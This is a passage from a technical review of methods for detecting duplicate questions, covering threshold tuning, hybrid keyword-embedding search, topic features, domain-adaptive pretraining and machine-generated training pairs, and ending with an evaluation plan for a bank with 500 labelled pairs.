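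*Augmented SBERT* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2020) used 3,000 Quora pairs to choose thresholds and another 3,000 to test them. An off-the-shelf multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder had a positive-class F1 of 74.2. BERT embeddings fine-tuned on 10,000 Quora pairs scored 73.4, and calling every pair a duplicate scored 66.7. With a suitable threshold, a general encoder can match an embedding model fine-tuned on thousands of pairs from the task.

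If only the share of duplicates has changed, and the model's probabilities are accurate, a team can calculate the new cut-off directly. Let π be the share of duplicates in training and π′ the share in use. The model should label a pair "duplicate" when its probability p satisfies

p / (1 − p) > [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − π′) / π′]

When the share of matching pairs falls from 37%, as in Quora's data, to 1%, as in a search system, the cut-off rises from 0.5 to about 0.98. The formula is less reliable when the text also changes, since Desai and Durrett found that BERT's confidence became less accurate on tweets.

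A new threshold can correct for label shift or for scores that are all too high, as in Chopra and colleagues' test, but it cannot help a model that ranks the pairs badly. Prashanth chose thresholds to suit each dataset, and the encoders still did worse on Fidelity's questions than on Quora's, so a bad threshold cannot fully explain that gap. Choosing a threshold is also uncertain when there are few labels. A precision of 93% measured on 80 flagged pairs is compatible with a true value from about 85% to 97%.

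### Combining embeddings with keywords

Embeddings can miss an exact product name that a keyword search would find. A hybrid system adds the two scores:

score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score

BM25 scores have no upper limit and cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the software first rescales both. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (2022) divides each BM25 score by the highest one for the same query and rescales the cosines in a similar way. The table shows results with α fixed at 0.8. They are measured by NDCG, which is higher when relevant results are nearer the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The embedding model had been trained on Quora's data but not on the other four datasets.

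| | BM25 | Embeddings | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.901 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.315 | 0.467 | 0.496 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0.268 | 0.296 | 0.327 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.698 | 0.681 | 0.753 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.744 |

Adding BM25 to the embeddings improved results by an average of about 2 points on the study's three familiar datasets and almost 10 points on the six unfamiliar ones. Embeddings evidently lose useful information about exact words when the text is unfamiliar. In finance, however, the gain was only 3 points, hardly more than on familiar data.

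The weight α settles at its best value with less than 5% of each dataset's training queries. *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026), which describes a search system for satellite data, calculates α instead of searching for the best value. It sets α to the neural model's share of the two methods' combined performance on training queries. For the FiQA scores above, this gives 0.467 / (0.467 + 0.315), or about 0.6.

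Keyword matching fails where shared words mislead, as in PAWS's word-swapped questions and many of the doctors' medical pairs, and BM25 ignores word order. A hybrid looks more promising on Fidelity's questions, where simple string matching ranked pairs better than any of Prashanth's off-the-shelf encoders, though Prashanth did not test one.

### Adding topics to BERT

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes a text by its mix of these groups. It learns them without labels, so it can connect a local term with related words even if BERT's pretraining text never mentioned it. Peinelt, Nguyen and Liakata (2020), in *tBERT*, added this information to a cross-encoder. They joined BERT's vector for the pair, C, to the average topic mix of the words in each text, W₁ and W₂:

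F = [C; W₁; W₂]

The output layer then classified each question pair using the longer vector F. On Quora, F1 rose only from 90.2 to 90.5. On questions from Qatar Living, a forum for expatriates, it rose from 47.3 to 52.4. The forum result seems to be only weak evidence that missing local vocabulary matters, because the same method gained at most 1.2 points on the forum's development data and each score is an average of only two training runs.

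Peinelt and colleagues then examined the pairs that only one of the two models had classified correctly. Among 41 forum question pairs with specialised words, the topic version had an F1 of 0.40 against BERT's 0.36. Among 60 pairs with names of people, places or products, it had 0.21 against BERT's 0.53. These small, overlapping samples do not suggest that topics reliably help with unfamiliar terms in questions. Topics helped more on a related task, choosing relevant answers from the same forum, where F1 rose from 0.704 to 0.768. Fine-tuning BERT for up to nine passes instead of three did not match that gain.

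### Continuing pretraining on the domain's text

Domain-adaptive pretraining adds a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. The developer collects unlabelled text from the target domain, trains the model to predict hidden words in it, as in general pretraining, and then fine-tunes the model on labelled examples. If the labelled examples stay the same, any gain comes from the added text.

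*Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) tested whether RoBERTa improves with further pretraining on text from the relevant field, using eight classification tasks in biomedicine, computer science, news and product reviews. Scores rose by 2.8 points on average. Much of that came from a 12.4-point gain on one task with only 139 test examples, and the average gain on the other seven was 1.4 points.

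The same study also included a control that most studies of specialised models lack, continued pretraining on text from an unrelated domain. This extra pretraining lowered scores by about one point on average, so additional training alone does not explain the gains.

One of their experiments resembles the situation of a company with few labels. It used 500 labelled examples to train a model to identify the role of each sentence in a medical abstract, such as method or result.

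| Text for the extra pretraining | Amount of text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 79.3 |
| The 500 labelled examples, without their labels | 80 KB | 79.8 |
| Unlabelled sentences from the same dataset | 27 MB | 83.4 |
| Biomedical papers | 47 GB | 82.5 |
| Biomedical papers, then the same dataset's sentences | 47 GB + 27 MB | 83.8 |

The 27 megabytes of closely matched text did slightly better than 47 gigabytes of papers. This suggests that a log of customers' queries may be more useful to a bank than a large library of financial reports, and it takes far less computing to use.

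In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Contextual Embeddings for Low-Resource Duplicate Question Detection*, Rochette, Yaghoobzadeh and Hazen (2019) applied the method to question matching, which was not among those tasks. They continued BERT's pretraining on a technical forum's unlabelled posts, then fine-tuned it on another forum's duplicates. Across nine combinations of forums, the average AUC(0.05), which covers only low false positive rates, rose from 0.838 to 0.914. It reached 0.930 when they used posts from 33 forums.

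They also tried labels from Quora and from Academia, a Stack Exchange forum about university life. Both share little vocabulary with the target, AskUbuntu. For the last column of the table, they froze the adapted BERT and trained only the output layer.

| Source of labels | Vocabulary overlap with AskUbuntu | BERT | Adapted BERT | Adapted BERT, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskUbuntu | 1.00 | 0.899 | 0.923 | 0.845 |
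| Academia | 0.09 | 0.601 | 0.854 | 0.758 |
| Quora | 0.12 | 0.515 | 0.609 | 0.670 |

Without adaptation, models trained on labels from Academia or Quora did badly on AskUbuntu. Adaptation closed about three-quarters of the gap between training on Academia's labels and training on AskUbuntu's own, but less than a fifth of the gap for Quora's. Unfamiliar text therefore explains most of the poor results with Academia but little of those with Quora, even though Quora's vocabulary is slightly closer to AskUbuntu's.

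Freezing BERT lowered the score with Academia's labels and raised it with Quora's. This agrees with the nearest-neighbour experiment, in which Quora's labels worked much better when they did not alter the network. Both results fit the explanation that Quora's selection of non-duplicates causes the failure.

The method is practical for a small team, because as few as 1,000 unlabelled questions from the target forum improved the results. Its main risk is using the wrong text. Gururangan and colleagues found that adapting a model to one task's text could make it worse at another task in the same domain. Adapting a model to a bank's press releases may similarly do little to improve its results on customers' search queries.

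### Creating training pairs without human labels

The title and body of a forum post usually describe the same problem in different words. In *Neural Duplicate Question Detection without Labeled Training Data*, Rücklé, Moosavi and Gurevych (2019) therefore trained a matching model to judge whether a title and a body belonged to the same post. In a second method, they trained another network to write a new title from each body, then treated the new and original titles as duplicates. Randomly chosen texts served as the non-matching examples.

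With the same number of training examples, both methods did about as well as adversarial adaptation, which averaged 0.840 on four forums. Their advantage was that almost every post supplied an example. Trained on all available posts, an LSTM averaged 0.886 with generated titles, 0.896 with titles and bodies, and 0.898 with both kinds of example, 5.8 points above adversarial adaptation.

BERT showed the same trade-off between quality and quantity. On AskUbuntu, it scored 0.862 after training on human-labelled duplicates and 0.841 after training on the same number of title-body pairs. With eight times as many pairs, it scored 0.897. However, on another AskUbuntu test, whose labels people had added by hand, 52.3% of BERT's top five suggestions were duplicates after training on real duplicates, compared with 49.6% after training on the larger set of title-body pairs.

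The training both exposes the model to the forum's language and gives it practice at matching, so these gains do not show how much each contributed. The method also requires longer texts, with a title and a body. A company's support emails might qualify, with their subject lines as titles, but a log of two-word searches has no bodies.

The generated titles contained errors that could be harmful in other domains. The title "Installing ubuntu 12.04.02 in uefi mode" became a question about version 16.04. If a bank's generator changed a tax year or an account type in the same way, it would teach the matching model that two questions with different answers are duplicates.

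### Using one model to label pairs for another

A cross-encoder handles new topics better than an embedding model but is too slow to search a large collection. Thakur and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a cross-encoder on Quora, used it to label pairs from another site, and trained an embedding model on those labels.

On Sprint's questions, this raised AUC(0.05) from 0.505 to 0.875, about the same as the 0.869 from training embeddings on Sprint's own labels. On AskUbuntu it rose only from 0.501 to 0.602, well below the 0.715 from training on AskUbuntu's labels. The embedding model's poor placement of unfamiliar text seems to explain the whole problem at Sprint but less than half of it at AskUbuntu. The cross-encoder can pass on its mistakes along with what it learned from Quora.

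The effect of adding machine-labelled pairs depends on how the pairs are chosen. On Quora's own data, embeddings with no added pairs had an F1 of 74.7. Adding random pairs lowered that to 73.4, because nearly all of them were obvious non-duplicates. Adding similar pairs selected with BM25 raised it to 79.0, close to the cross-encoder's 81.2.

### Pairs written by large language models

Large language models can now write the questions as well. In *Teaching Dense Retrieval Models to Specialize with Listwise Distillation* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 100,000 search queries for passages from a collection in one to two hours on a single graphics card. Some were poor, so a cross-encoder had to filter them.

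Writing good non-duplicates is harder. *Don't Retrieve, Generate* (2025) compares wrong answers written by four language models with ones that BM25 or a cross-encoder found in the collection. On ten retrieval datasets, a small search model averaged about 0.36 when trained on BM25's examples and about 0.37 when trained on the cross-encoder's. Adding the language models' examples lowered these averages to 0.34 and 0.31. Although the tests used passages rather than pairs of questions, and the researchers simply pooled the examples, real near-misses from a company's own collection look like the safer choice.

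Gill and colleagues improved medical matching with synthetic pairs, probably in part because their prompts described the same distinction that the doctors had made. But a generated non-duplicate can differ too much from the original question. For a question about the symptoms of early diabetes, their sample non-duplicate is about health risks in children with type 1 diabetes. It changes both the patient and the topic, so it teaches the model little about when similar questions need different answers. A bank would have to prompt for pairs that differ only in the detail that changes the answer, then have staff check a sample.

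### How many of the domain's own labels?

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured how many labelled examples BERT or RoBERTa needs to overtake larger models. The average across eight tasks was about 100, but tasks with only two labels usually needed many more.

MRPC, the set of paired news sentences, was the closest of the eight to question matching. On average scores, a small fine-tuned model needed about 350 labelled pairs to beat the best model prompted without examples, and 375 to beat the best one prompted with examples. To stay ahead after allowing for variation between runs, it needed about 500 and 700 pairs respectively. The prompted models included GPT-4o mini and open models of up to 13 billion parameters, so a small model may need more pairs to beat the models of 2026.

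Several learning curves suggest that the first few thousand pairs bring most of the benefit. When Nangia and Bowman increased BERT's Quora training set from 500 pairs to 5,000, its accuracy rose by 6.8 points. Adding the other 359,000 pairs raised it by only another 7.1 points. On AskUbuntu and SuperUser, Rochette and colleagues found no improvement from using more than half of the available labels, or about 4,500 duplicates.

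Pretraining on the target text can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. After adaptation to AskUbuntu, BERT did better with 1% of the labels (about 90 duplicates and their random non-duplicates) than unadapted BERT did with all of them. A bank would probably need more than 90 duplicates, because random non-duplicates are much easier to reject than the similar questions its search system would return.

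Small training sets also make results unstable. Thakur and colleagues trained the same embedding model on 1,400 pairs of Spanish sentences with different random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the examples. The best and worst runs differed by more than 21 points. Training several times and keeping the run that does best on development data reduces the risk of ending up with a poor model.

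An improvement from training on the domain's own labels doesn't identify the cause by itself. A fairer test is to train two copies of a model on the same number of question pairs, one on pairs from the bank and the other on pairs from Quora. If the bank's pairs work much better, the advantage cannot come from having more data.

### A plan for 500 labelled pairs

Suppose a bank has 500 labelled pairs, each containing a customer's query and a stored question that the bank's search software returned, and 40% of the pairs are duplicates. Two employees should independently label 100 of these pairs. If they agree on about 85%, the true rate of agreement is probably within seven points of that, and the bank shouldn't expect any model to score much higher.

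The team should set aside 200 pairs for a final test and divide the other 300 into five groups of 60. Pairs that share a question should stay together, either in the final test or in the same group. To assess a method, the team fits it on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and rotates the groups until all 300 pairs have a prediction.

The baselines should include the constant answer "not duplicate", which scores 60%, and BM25 with a chosen threshold. The team should also run a general embedding model, a large language model prompted with the bank's rule, and a cross-encoder fine-tuned on Quora. A small model fine-tuned on 240 of the bank's pairs may well lose to the prompted model, since MRPC required 350 or more pairs.

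Each of the next comparisons changes one thing. In every comparison after the first row, which tests the threshold, both versions should have thresholds chosen on the bank's pairs. Otherwise, a gain from a better threshold could be mistaken for the effect of another change.

| Change | What a clear gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| Move the Quora-trained model's cut-off from 0.5 to the best value for the bank | A different share of duplicates, or badly scaled scores |
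| Add BM25 to the embedding score | Embeddings lose exact terms |
| Expand abbreviations with the bank's glossary | Unfamiliar words |
| Continue pretraining on unlabelled queries, then fine-tune on Quora | Unfamiliar text in general |
| After that pretraining, fine-tune on 240 of the bank's pairs instead of 240 of Quora's | A different selection of pairs, or a different rule for "same question" |

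The last comparison does not distinguish between its two possible causes. Having the bank's staff relabel a sample of Quora's question pairs would help to tell them apart.

If two methods disagree on a fifth of the 300 pairs, one has to get at least 16 more right than the other, a lead of about five points, before chance is an unlikely explanation. With five comparisons, there is still roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one such lead arose by chance. The team should therefore use the 200 reserved pairs only once, on the system it intends to adopt. If that system is 80% accurate, the margin of error is about 5.5 points.

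A test of this size could detect a gain as large as the one from adapting BERT to AskUbuntu with Academia's labels. Domain-adaptive pretraining gained between zero and 3.5 points on seven of Gururangan and colleagues' eight tasks, and the test would probably miss gains that small. To distinguish a two-point lead from chance at the same rate of disagreement, the team would need about 1,900 test pairs.
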